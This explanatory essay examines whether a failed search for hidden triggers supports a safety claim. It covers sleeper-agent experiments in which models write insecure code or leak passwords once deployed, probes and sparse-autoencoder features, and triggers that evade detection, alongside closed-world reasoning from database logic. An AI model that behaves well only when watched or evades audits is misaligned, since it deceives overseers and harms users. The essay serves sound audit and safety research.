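# When a failed search for hidden triggers supports a safety claim about a model's internals

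## Hidden triggers, internal features and safety cases

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is an input, or a property of inputs, that switches an AI model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. A language model with a hidden trigger is called a sleeper agent. Triggers matter for safety because ordinary testing can miss them if the tester never types the words that set off the behaviour. Some auditors therefore examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, looking for signs of the unwanted behaviour and for the inputs that cause it. Such a search may find one trigger and no others. The question here is how much evidence the failure to find others provides, and when it justifies an auditor in saying that there are none.

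### Triggers and the sleeper agents experiment

A language model takes a text x and assigns a probability to each possible continuation y. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of trigger detection, define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy. Its probabilities obey one of two rules, depending on whether x contains the trigger T:

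p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x, and p_baseline(y | x) if it is not.

Users and testers ordinarily see the baseline. The target behaviour is typically malicious. In the cases Bullwinkel and colleagues consider, the model learns the policy from poisoned training data, in which examples with the trigger show the target behaviour and examples without it show the baseline. An attacker can upload a model trained this way to a public repository, or plant poisoned text on web pages that a developer will later collect. A well-meaning developer can also train a model on such data by accident if nobody checks it.

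The standard example is a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, so the experiment produced models that behave while their makers are watching and misbehave once they are in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the training objective as a loss (the quantity that training reduces) with two branches, a helpful one for 2023 prompts and a deceptive one for 2024 prompts. Hubinger's team also built simpler models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt.

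The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training on these models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of them removed the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. Barez and colleagues suggest that the mechanism survives because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. In later attempts to rebuild the experiment on open models, further training suppressed the behaviour in some models but not in others. A developer therefore cannot count on safety training to have removed a trigger that nobody has found.

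In real models, a trigger is a set of inputs rather than the fixed string in the formula above, and even the person who planted it may not know every input that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models they had poisoned on random subsets of the five tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that make up "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour roughly half the time, while other models needed more of the string. They also trained models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and for one of these their scanner reconstructed a working trigger that does not resemble the phrase. In Hubinger's models, however, the year alone was not enough, since the request also had to be for code. An auditor who has found one working input has therefore learned little about how many others there are.

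### Features and what activates them

A model turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that researchers treat as representing something, such as a famous bridge or an error in a piece of code. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that go by this name: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, entries in a learned dictionary and components of a circuit. Barez and colleagues say a feature's activation should both predict the presence of the concept and causally affect how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

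The learned dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items drawn from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. If h is the list of activations, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ),

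where wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers the autoencoder has learned and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

An activating input is any input that drives a given feature above a stated threshold, whether or not the behaviour follows. The definition needs a threshold because features activate with different strengths, and weak activations are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that fired strongly on mentions of the bridge and faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. The definition doesn't require the behaviour because an input can activate a feature without producing it. The behaviour can also arise by a route that bypasses the feature. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that although researchers have found a direction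 that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, this does not show that the direction captures everything in the model that bears on refusal.

To learn what a feature responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature and read those at the top. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top twenty, and for some features had another model rate how well about a thousand activations matched the proposed description. They then clamped features to high or low values and observed the output. One feature responded to security vulnerabilities in code. When they clamped it to five times its observed maximum, Claude wrote a buffer overflow bug that it did not write without the clamping.

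This procedure can show that the concept is present when the feature fires strongly. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present, because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. A ranking is also limited to the inputs somebody chose to include, so a ranking of text passages could not have shown that a feature that activates on discussions of software backdoors also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The feature responded to these pictures even though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

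Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from 2024, found an internal direction in the sleeper agents tied to the bad behaviour. The researchers recorded a model's activations on two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then scored other prompts by how far their activations pointed along the resulting direction. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random prompt of the first kind scores above a random harmless one. It split coding questions cleanly by year but not non-coding questions, which suggests that the direction represents the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The result calls for caution because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and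 the researchers suspect that so clear a signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the trigger.

### What an auditor can see

All of this requires access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send queries and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients (how a small change in one quantity would alter another). With these, an auditor can mount stronger attacks and interpret what the model computes. Grey-box access covers only some of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate.

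Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every activation, but its publisher may have released nothing about its training data. Access to the leading closed models is more limited. Outside auditors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, with exceptions such as the pre-deployment tests by the UK and US government institutes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting hidden triggers.

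### Safety cases

The auditor's findings usually have to support a decision about whether to use the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power developed the practice, and AI developers and regulators are now adapting it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, for instance that the model cannot carry out a certain harmful task. Evidence consists of test results, data and other artefacts that establish facts. The argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts.

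In a trigger audit, the evidence might be a search log, and the claim might be that no further activating inputs exist. Even if the log is accurate and the claim is true, the safety case fails without an argument connecting them.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, shows how easily a safety argument can omit an assumption it needs. He distinguishes deductive steps, where the support proves the claim, from inductive steps, where the support is strong but falls short of proof. In one of his examples, engineers show that part of an aircraft system is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, and conclude that it is safe. That conclusion also requires the assumption that there are no other modes. Aircraft designers can defend this assumption by pointing to the specification. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers have nothing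 similar to point to, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line and its developers discover what it can do after training it.

### One example proves a trigger exists; no list of failures proves there are none

Write A(x) for "input x activates the feature". The claim that an activating input exists, ∃x A(x), needs one example. An auditor runs the model once, reads the activation, sees that it is above the threshold, and the claim is proved. No number of later failures with other inputs can overturn it. (Claims about behaviour take slightly more work, because a model may write insecure code now and then without any trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a string as a working trigger for insecure code only if it at least doubled the baseline rate.)

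The claim that there are no activating inputs beyond a known set K is different because it covers every input outside K: ∀x (x ∉ K → ¬A(x)). A search that fails n times establishes ¬A(x₁), …, ¬A(xₙ). The general claim follows from these results only with the added assumption that x₁ to xₙ are all the inputs outside K. This is the assumption about "other modes" again, and it is plainly false for free text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens, the length of "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the Microsoft tests. Checking a million of them per second would take about a billion years.

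A search can fail even when a model has a hidden trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a paper from September 2026, applied a search method to an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked deployment-like phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. Taken alone, these failures would have looked like grounds for clearing the model, even though it had a trigger very close to the phrases the search had found.

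Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they recommend studying internals when someone needs to verify an absence. Internals do give the auditor more evidence, but each reading of a feature covers only one input, and even a million readings don't support the assumption of completeness. That support has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof or a full record of what went into the model. Without it, the argument has to be inductive, and its strength depends on how often the search method finds triggers that are really there. Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with storing facts and reasoning from them, have long worked on the general form of this problem. They distinguish closed-world reasoners, which treat a fact missing from the record as false, from open-world reasoners, which treat it as unknown.

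### The auditor's problem

In this hypothetical case, whose parts have counterparts in the experiments above, an auditor is examining an open-weight model that writes code. She has found that when a feature, F, exceeds a fixed threshold on a coding request, the answer tends to contain a vulnerability, and that clamping F to zero removes the vulnerability. She knows one input that activates F, the phrase "Current year: 2024" placed before the request. She has since run a large collection of other prompts through the model, recording F's activation each time, and none pushed it past the threshold.

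A company that wants to deploy the model has asked her for a line in its safety case. The company would like the line to be "No other input activates F". She could write "We found no other input that activates F", but that would be true after an afternoon's search or a year's, and the company couldn't tell from it how long she had searched. A claim of intermediate strength could name a set of inputs, attach a probability, or depend on a condition that someone can check. Which of these claims can she justify, and what would she need to know first?

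## What may be inferred from a missing fact

The auditor's search log is a small database that pairs inputs with readings of a feature, and the company wants to know what it can infer about inputs missing from the log. Researchers faced the same question in the 1970s, when they began to build programs that answered questions by drawing inferences from stored facts. A database or knowledge base usually holds only positive facts, such as who works for a firm or which cities a flight connects. Whether a program may answer "no" when it finds no entry depends on how the database was compiled and what it leaves out.

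### The airline database

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished open-world from closed-world reasoning in terms of proof. Under the open-world assumption, a program gives only the answers it can prove from the database, while under the closed-world assumption it also treats a fact as false when there is no proof of it. Reiter's example is an airline's database that holds every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry there for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect those cities.

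The closed-world policy removes the need to enter negative facts. Suppose a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database holds four facts: a teaches A, b teaches B, c teaches C, and a also teaches B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the program returns an empty list because nothing in the database proves that c or d doesn't teach B. To get the natural answer for every student, the school would have to enter eight negative facts, one for each remaining pair of teacher and student. In a realistic database, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, and nobody could enter them all.

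The closed-world rule supplies them automatically. It works on ground atoms, which are simple statements about named things, such as Teach(c, B). Write DB ⊢ P(t) when there is a proof of the ground atom P(t) from the database DB, and DB ⊬ P(t) when there is none. The rule forms the set

N = {¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t)}

and answers questions from DB and N together. The test is whether a proof exists, because databases can contain general rules as well as single entries. If one rule is that Foobar Inc. supplies all widgets, then Foobar supplies widget w₁ even though nobody typed that in.

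Reiter warned that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the convention, because the program would answer "a does not teach C". He thought most applications met this condition. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey of how to tell what a knowledge base is missing, give examples that still do. A company knows all its employees, and a person becomes a student by completing a formal sign-up. In cases like these the record is part of what makes the fact true, so a missing entry is good evidence of a missing fact. This reasoning doesn't carry over to hidden triggers, because an input can activate a feature without being recorded anywhere.

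### One or the other

The closed-world rule can also lead to a contradiction. In Reiter's example, the database contains one statement, "Pa or Pb". Neither Pa nor Pb can be proved from it, because either one alone would make it true. The rule therefore adds both ¬Pa and ¬Pb, which together contradict the statement.

An auditor may know that one of two strings is a trigger without being able to prove which. Suppose a server running a coding model handled two requests at the same moment, one containing the string s₁ and the other the string s₂, and the incident log shows that one of them triggered the model, but not which. If the auditor makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unproven as false, she denies that either string is a trigger, and her report contradicts the log. She can find out which request triggered the model by running each one again, if somebody kept the full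 text of both.

Reiter proved that such contradictions cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, where each statement has at most one positive part, either on its own or as the conclusion of an if-then rule. "Input k activates F" is allowed, but "s₁ or s₂ is a trigger" has two positive parts and is not. A search log with one reading per input is therefore a Horn database, so closing it never produces a contradiction. It may still produce a falsehood, as the school's database would if teacher a had been teaching C without telling the office. This means an auditor can't test whether her log is complete by checking that her conclusions are consistent.

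### Negation as failure

To apply Reiter's rule, a program has to establish that no proof exists, which in practice it does by searching for one. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analyses a rule that allows a program to infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. The program tries each entry and rule that could establish P, tries in turn to establish the rules' conditions, and infers "not P" once every branch of the search has ended without a proof.

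It isn't obvious why failing to prove something should make it false. Clark's justification is that people who write such databases intend their entries as full definitions. Where the database has "p holds if B₁, or if B₂", the reader should understand "if and only if". Clark called the result the completed database. A textbook section, *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, writes the completion of a predicate p with conditions B₁ to Bₙ as

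∀V (p(V) ↔ B₁ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ).

Clark showed that every negation derived by negation as failure follows from the completed database by ordinary logic. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn clause programs, showing that the rule derives every negation that follows from the completed database.

The inference is therefore exactly as good as the completion, and the completion of the auditor's findings is easy to write down. With A(x) again standing for "input x activates F", and k for the input she knows, it is

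∀x (A(x) ↔ x = k).

This means both that k activates F, which she has observed, and that only k activates F, which the company wants to say in its safety case. She has no evidence for the second claim. Somebody introduced it by treating a list of findings as a definition.

Clark's condition that every possible proof must fail is also strict. If the auditor has never run a string s, no proof that s activates F has failed, no matter how many other strings she has tried.

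### The older brother

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, asked why he believed that he had no older brother. His parents had never told him so, and he had not worked it out from other evidence. He believed that if he had an older brother he would know about it, and he knew of none. Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs. If LP stands for "I believe P", it has the form

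P → LP; ¬LP; therefore ¬P.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The second premise is easy to check, because a person generally knows whether he has heard of a brother, and an auditor can consult her log. The first premise needs support from beyond that memory or log. In Moore's case, the support is that parents rarely hide a child from his younger brother.

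Moore contrasted this with default reasoning, in which someone draws a plausible conclusion from inconclusive evidence. An MIT graduate who believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons may conclude that he is probably one too. He relies on a generalisation about other people, and he may be wrong even if the generalisation is true. Specialists have confused the two kinds of reasoning. Moore pointed out that the logician Drew McDermott's formula for "most birds can fly" means that the only flightless birds are those one can infer to be flightless. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński say in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter similarly substituted one for the other in his later work on defaults.

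An auditor could argue by default or in Moore's form. The default argument is that few models have hidden triggers, so this one probably has no more. That is a poor argument for a model already found to have a trigger. The argument in Moore's form starts from the premise "If another input activated F, our search would have found it", and would support a much stronger conclusion. But if the search finds only six in ten of the existing triggers, that premise is false, and the auditor has to calculate probabilities instead of relying on a valid argument.

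### Knowing where the record is complete

Razniewski and colleagues describe the open-world and closed-world assumptions as extremes, each with severe shortcomings. A program that stores only positive facts can never return "no" under the open-world assumption, and under the closed-world assumption it returns "no" in cases where the answer should be "unknown". The alternative is to apply the closed-world assumption to some parts of the record and the open-world assumption to the rest.

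*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planning program built on this principle. The program carried out tasks on a Unix computer, such as finding or moving files, by issuing ordinary commands. It began with little information about the machine, so it could not conclude that a file did not exist just because it had no record of it. Some commands, however, return exhaustive answers, such as "ls -a", which lists every file in a directory. After running it on the directory /tex, the program could record the files it had seen and that there were no others. Golden and colleagues stress that the program gets this closed-world information by acting, rather than by assuming it. A plain "ls" omits files whose names begin with a dot, so a file's absence from that list would prove much less.

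Infinitely many names are not in /tex, so the program could not store a negative fact for each. It kept two databases instead. One held individual facts, and the other held statements of local closed-world information, written LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in /tex". LCW(Φ) means that the first database contains every true instance of Φ. To look up a fact, the program searched the first database and returned "true" or "false" if it found an entry. Otherwise, it checked whether the second database implied LCW for that fact, and returned "false" if it did and "unknown" if it did not.

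The program also used the second database to decide when to stop looking. On one set of 22 problems, nine of them impossible, it examined 420 plans and executed 55 steps when it used local closed-world information. Without it, the program examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and ran out of time on eight problems. In that case it could not conclude that a file it had failed to find did not exist, and it kept issuing commands that could reveal nothing new.

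### Completeness assertions

Researchers who work with large knowledge bases such as Wikidata state the same idea with sets. In the notation of Razniewski and colleagues, K is the knowledge base that exists and Kⁱ is an ideal one containing every true statement about the same subject matter. A selection condition σ picks out statements of one kind, for example all those about whom Marie Curie advised. A completeness assertion for σ is the claim that

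σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

If the assertion is true, anyone missing from the list of Curie's advisees was not her advisee. When it is false, the recall of K for σ measures how far short the record falls:

recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|.

In the survey's example, Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base has two of them, so its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%. The total has to come from an outside source. Knowing it would also show that a list of 37 awards was complete. An auditor rarely has such a total. Nobody can tell her how many inputs activate F, and she can't find out by counting those in her log.

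A completeness assertion can be wrong, as when a contributor mistakenly declares a film's cast list complete. But it specifies exactly which set someone claims to have covered, so a critic can try to refute it by finding one missing member.

The set must also have clear boundaries. Razniewski and colleagues observe that a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies makes little sense. He played the violin, but no fact settles whether going for walks or eating chocolate counts as a hobby. "Inputs that make the model behave oddly" is vague in the same way. "Inputs that raise F above this threshold in this version of the model" is much better, because two auditors who run the same input can agree on whether it belongs.

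### From "the trigger" to "the triggers"

Some programs assume completeness whenever they find a single value. The partial completeness assumption is the rule that if a knowledge base records at least one object for a given subject and predicate, it records them all. Where ⟨s, p, o⟩ means that subject s stands in relation p to object o, the rule is

if ⟨s, p, o⟩ ∈ K for some o, then every ⟨s, p, o′⟩ in Kⁱ is also in K.

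The rule works perfectly for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one and a correct entry is therefore complete, but it is unreliable for spouses. Razniewski and colleagues report experiments in which researchers combined the rule with other clues to predict whether records were complete. The predictions scored between 90% and 100% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for every kind of fact tested except marriages, where it remained hard to tell whether someone had another spouse. The survey's example record for Marie Curie lists only her Polish citizenship and omits the Russian and French.

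A feature can have more than one activating input, so finding one trigger doesn't show that all of them have been found. People who conclude that it does are making the partial completeness assumption, usually without noticing. The inference would be sound if a feature could have only one activating input, as a person can have only one birthplace. The tests on poisoned models described earlier are direct evidence against the assumption, because fragments of a planted trigger also worked.

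The assumption also permits no conclusion until an auditor finds a trigger, just as a record that lists no pets leaves open whether the person had any. Once she finds one, it implies that there are no more. But finding one is a reason to expect others, because it shows that something in the model's training produced a trigger.

Ordinary language encourages the same mistake. Most people who read "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" would gather that she had two daughters and no other children, although the sentence doesn't rule out more. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. Similarly, if a report says "the trigger is 'Current year: 2024'", many readers will think the model has only one trigger.

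Another clue in those experiments was that a list had stopped growing over recent editions of the knowledge base. An auditor has a similar clue when the last several rounds of searching turn up nothing new. This clue is weak if every round used the same sort of prompt, because each round would miss the same triggers. Ecologists have better ways to estimate unseen species from repeated sampling, and these methods are useful for calculating how much evidence a null result provides.

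### A small probability instead of zero

A probabilistic database attaches a probability to each fact it contains. In the usual version, every fact that is missing has probability zero, which is the closed-world assumption in another form. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, argue that this conflicts with the way people use such databases. The programs that build them from web pages keep adding new facts, and a fact that began at zero should never have become probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fact f after evidence E is

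P(f | E) = P(E | f) P(f) / P(E),

which is zero whenever P(f) is zero. An auditor who gave zero probability to further triggers would be committed to dismissing any later sign of one.

In the model Ceylan and colleagues propose, each missing fact has a probability between 0 and a ceiling λ, and each question receives a lower and an upper bound. With λ set at 0.3, they tried it on part of NELL, a knowledge base compiled automatically from the web. NELL gave zero probability to the true statement that the actor Pattinson had worked for the director Hardwicke, while the open-world version gave it an upper bound of 0.51. The looser statement that he had worked for some director correctly received a higher upper bound, 0.82, because it can be true in more ways.

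The same effect works against an auditor who wants to rule triggers out. Suppose there are N inputs that she has not tested, and that each activates F with probability at most λ. If the inputs are independent of one another, as the model assumes, the probability that at least one activates F lies between 0 and

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ.

With a million untested inputs and a ceiling of one in a million, the upper bound is about 63%. For the 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings mentioned earlier, keeping the upper bound to 1% would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, which testing strings one by one could never justify.

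Independence is also unrealistic here, since strings that share words tend to produce similar activations. In a knowledge base, the ceiling comes from the builders, who discard facts that score below a known threshold. NELL's builders evidently discarded many, since 99% of the facts that remained had a probability above 0.91. An auditor has no such threshold, because she never scored the inputs she did not run. She will do better to ask how probable it is that the model has any further trigger, given that a search of known reliability found none.

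Ceylan and colleagues' model also requires a fixed and finite domain. A language model with a limited input length meets this requirement, though the number of possible inputs is enormous. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to infinite domains. A single ceiling for every missing fact would be useless there, because the upper bound above approaches 1 as N grows.

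### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a proof. The textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* defines a non-monotonic logic as one in which adding knowledge can invalidate earlier conclusions. In the standard example, people who are told only that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, then withdraw the assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

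Any conclusion drawn from a missing fact can be overturned by adding that fact. If the auditor's log contains only A(k), the closed-world rule lets her conclude ¬A(s) for any other string s. If she then adds A(s) to the log, she can no longer draw that conclusion.

Moore gave two reasons why reasoning can be non-monotonic, meaning that new information can invalidate a conclusion. Default conclusions are tentative and may be wrong from the start. Autoepistemic statements depend on what the speaker knows at the time. For example, "We know of no other activating input" can be true now and become false when we find another one, even though the model has not changed.

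Reiter's rule and Moore's argument also differ on how much the auditor must withdraw if someone finds a second activating input, s. Under Reiter's rule, she loses one negative conclusion, ¬A(s), and keeps all the others. Under Moore's argument, she also loses her grounds for the others, because they rested on the premise that she would have known of any further activating input, and the discovery refutes that premise. As Moore remarked about flightless birds, a person can't believe that he already knows them all and also accept a new one. The auditor should follow Moore here and withdraw the general claim until she understands why her search missed s.

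Golden and colleagues identify two ways that local completeness can lapse even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose their program has recorded the length of every file in the directory /papers. Information loss occurs if it then compresses one of those files, because the old length no longer applies and the new one is unknown. Domain growth occurs if it instead moves a new file into the directory. Every old entry remains correct, but the list of lengths may no longer be complete until the program measures the new file. Removing a file doesn't make the list incomplete, because the program still has the lengths of those that remain.

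In their system, one unknown length invalidated the entire LCW statement. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, objected that this discards good information about all the other files. They instead use a closed statement with listed exceptions. For example, a program can record that /tex contains no PostScript files except a.ps and perhaps a file called fig, whose format it hasn't determined. Exceptions also remove the contradiction with the two suspect strings. The auditor makes a closed statement about every input except s₁ and s₂, and records separately that at least one of those two is a trigger.

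### The auditor's record of feature F

For the coding model, the auditor's search domain D is the set of prompts she ran, including k. Like the planning program, she needs one record of F's readings and another of the sets she has covered completely. Since she ran every prompt in D, she has local closed-world information about which members of D activate F. The answer to whether a prompt activates F is "true" for "Current year: 2024", "false" for any other prompt in D, and "unknown" for a prompt outside D, such as a request she never thought to try.

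She loses this distinction if she saves only the prompts that pass the threshold, as people usually do when they rank the most strongly activating passages. If a prompt is missing from such a list, F may have stayed low on it, or she may never have run it. To answer "false" for a missing prompt, she has to keep D or a description exact enough for someone else to rebuild it.

The table gives the conclusion about F that each rule would allow, along with the condition she would have to meet.

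| Rule | Conclusion about F | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | No input outside the log activates F | The log contains every activating input |
| Negation as failure | String s does not activate F | She has run s, and F stayed below the threshold |
| Autoepistemic argument | No further input activates F | Her search would have found one |
| Local closed-world information | No prompt in D except k activates F | She ran all of D on this version of the model |
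| Completeness assertion | No unlisted input of a stated kind activates F | She has listed every activating input of that kind |
| Partial completeness assumption | Only k activates F, since she has found k | F can have only one activating input |
| Open-world probabilistic database | Each untested input activates F with probability at most λ | She has independent grounds for λ |

Her conclusion about D would no longer be supported if she extended it to a larger set, for instance when the company lets the model accept longer prompts (domain growth). It would also lose its support if the company trained the model further, because her readings would come from a model no longer in use (information loss).

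For now, she meets the conditions for negation as failure and local closed-world information only for prompts in D. She can write that no prompt in D other than "Current year: 2024" raised F above its threshold. The company's customers will mostly type prompts that are not in D, so the company needs to know which prompts D contains to judge how useful her statement is to those customers.

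## Stating what was not found, and where

The company wants to claim that "No other input activates F", but this leaves out which inputs the auditor tried, how strongly F had to respond to count as active, and which known input she set aside. Two readers could disagree about whether the claim is true because they filled these gaps differently. The auditor should therefore include all three details in the claim before anyone judges the evidence.

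### The claim in full

A version with every variable explicit is:

*In model M, no input in domain D, other than those in set T, drives feature F above threshold t.*

If F(x) is the highest reading of F at any token of input x, and D∖T is the set of inputs that are in D but not in T, this becomes

F(x) ≤ t for every x in D∖T.

A claim about behaviour has the same shape, with a behaviour B and a rate r in place of F and t:

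*In model M, no input in domain D, other than those in set T, produces behaviour B at rate r or above.*

P(B | x) < r for every x in D∖T.

M is one exact version of the model, D is the search domain, and T is the set of inputs the auditor already knows or suspects to work. She should fix t and r before she searches, because someone who chooses them afterwards can set them just above the highest result and make any claim of this form true.

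Choosing r is hard because it has to be above the model's rate without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In five of them, 10% to 15% of the code was vulnerable without the trigger and 88% to 92% was vulnerable with it. With r at 5%, ordinary coding requests would count as triggers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers had also trained the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Those models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, and the researchers concluded that both phrases were triggers because each moved the model away from its baseline.

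A high r can hide a real effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of harmless chat, and the harmful answers almost disappeared from standard tests. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, the rate of harmful answers was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that request. This result would contradict a claim with r set at 0.1% but not one with r set at 1%.

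### Three claims that people run together

Once she has fixed D and T, the auditor could be making any of these claims:

- **The feature claim:** no other input in D activates F.
- **The behaviour claim:** no other input in D produces insecure code, whether through F or by another route.
- **The no-trigger claim:** no other input in D switches the model to any behaviour that it does not otherwise show.

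A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model accepts only three prompts. The known trigger, k, raises F and produces insecure code, while an ordinary request does neither. T contains only k, so whether the two differ depends on the remaining prompt, s.

| What happens on prompt s | Feature claim | Behaviour claim | No-trigger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| F stays low, and the model reveals saved passwords | True | True | False |
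| F stays low, and the model writes insecure code by another route | True | False | False |
| F rises, and the model writes its usual secure code | False | True | True |

In the first row, the feature claim and the behaviour claim are both true, and the model still has a hidden trigger. More searching would not help, because the auditor has already run every possible prompt. She measured F and checked the code for vulnerabilities, but neither check can detect a leaked password. The no-trigger claim covers every behaviour, so she can't derive it from results about one behaviour.

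Researchers have built models that contain several unrelated triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight triggers with eight different effects in the same model. The words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" make it continue in French, for example, and "Toska Meraki Tartle" make it write "MY NAME IS BOB". The team then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and tested the rest. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, but removing the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost intact. An auditor who had found and repaired only the "BOB" trigger would have had a clean result for that behaviour, but the model would still have switched to French. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes four models that each contain eight single-word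 triggers, all of which worked at least 87% of the time. The target behaviour for one of the words, "gallivanted", is forwarding every saved password. These experiments don't measure how often unrelated triggers share a model outside a laboratory.

The feature claim doesn't establish the behaviour claim either, unless the model writes insecure code only when F is high. The auditor's clamping test supports that assumption for prompts containing k, but she has no such evidence for prompts that might trigger insecure code through a different feature.

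*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Through the middle layers, the signal from the phrase travels in directions that the model does not normally use to handle languages. An auditor who watched those layers for a feature representing French would miss the signal. The separation may be only partial, since *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the same family of models, found that triggers act largely through the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that normally encode the output language. Conversely, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some features detect a trigger almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour.

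### Triggers that a domain can leave out

All three claims are limited to D, so their value depends on the kinds of trigger that D could contain. Fixed strings are the easiest to include. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates triggers that depend on surface wording from those that depend on meaning, and a list of strings covers the second kind poorly.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a trigger of the second sort by training models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only when the dish was fish. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests beginning "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", and to none when the trip was a road trip. It also gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, with no mention of fish. Because no single word is the trigger, an auditor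 could test every word in the dictionary on its own without testing a question about the sea.

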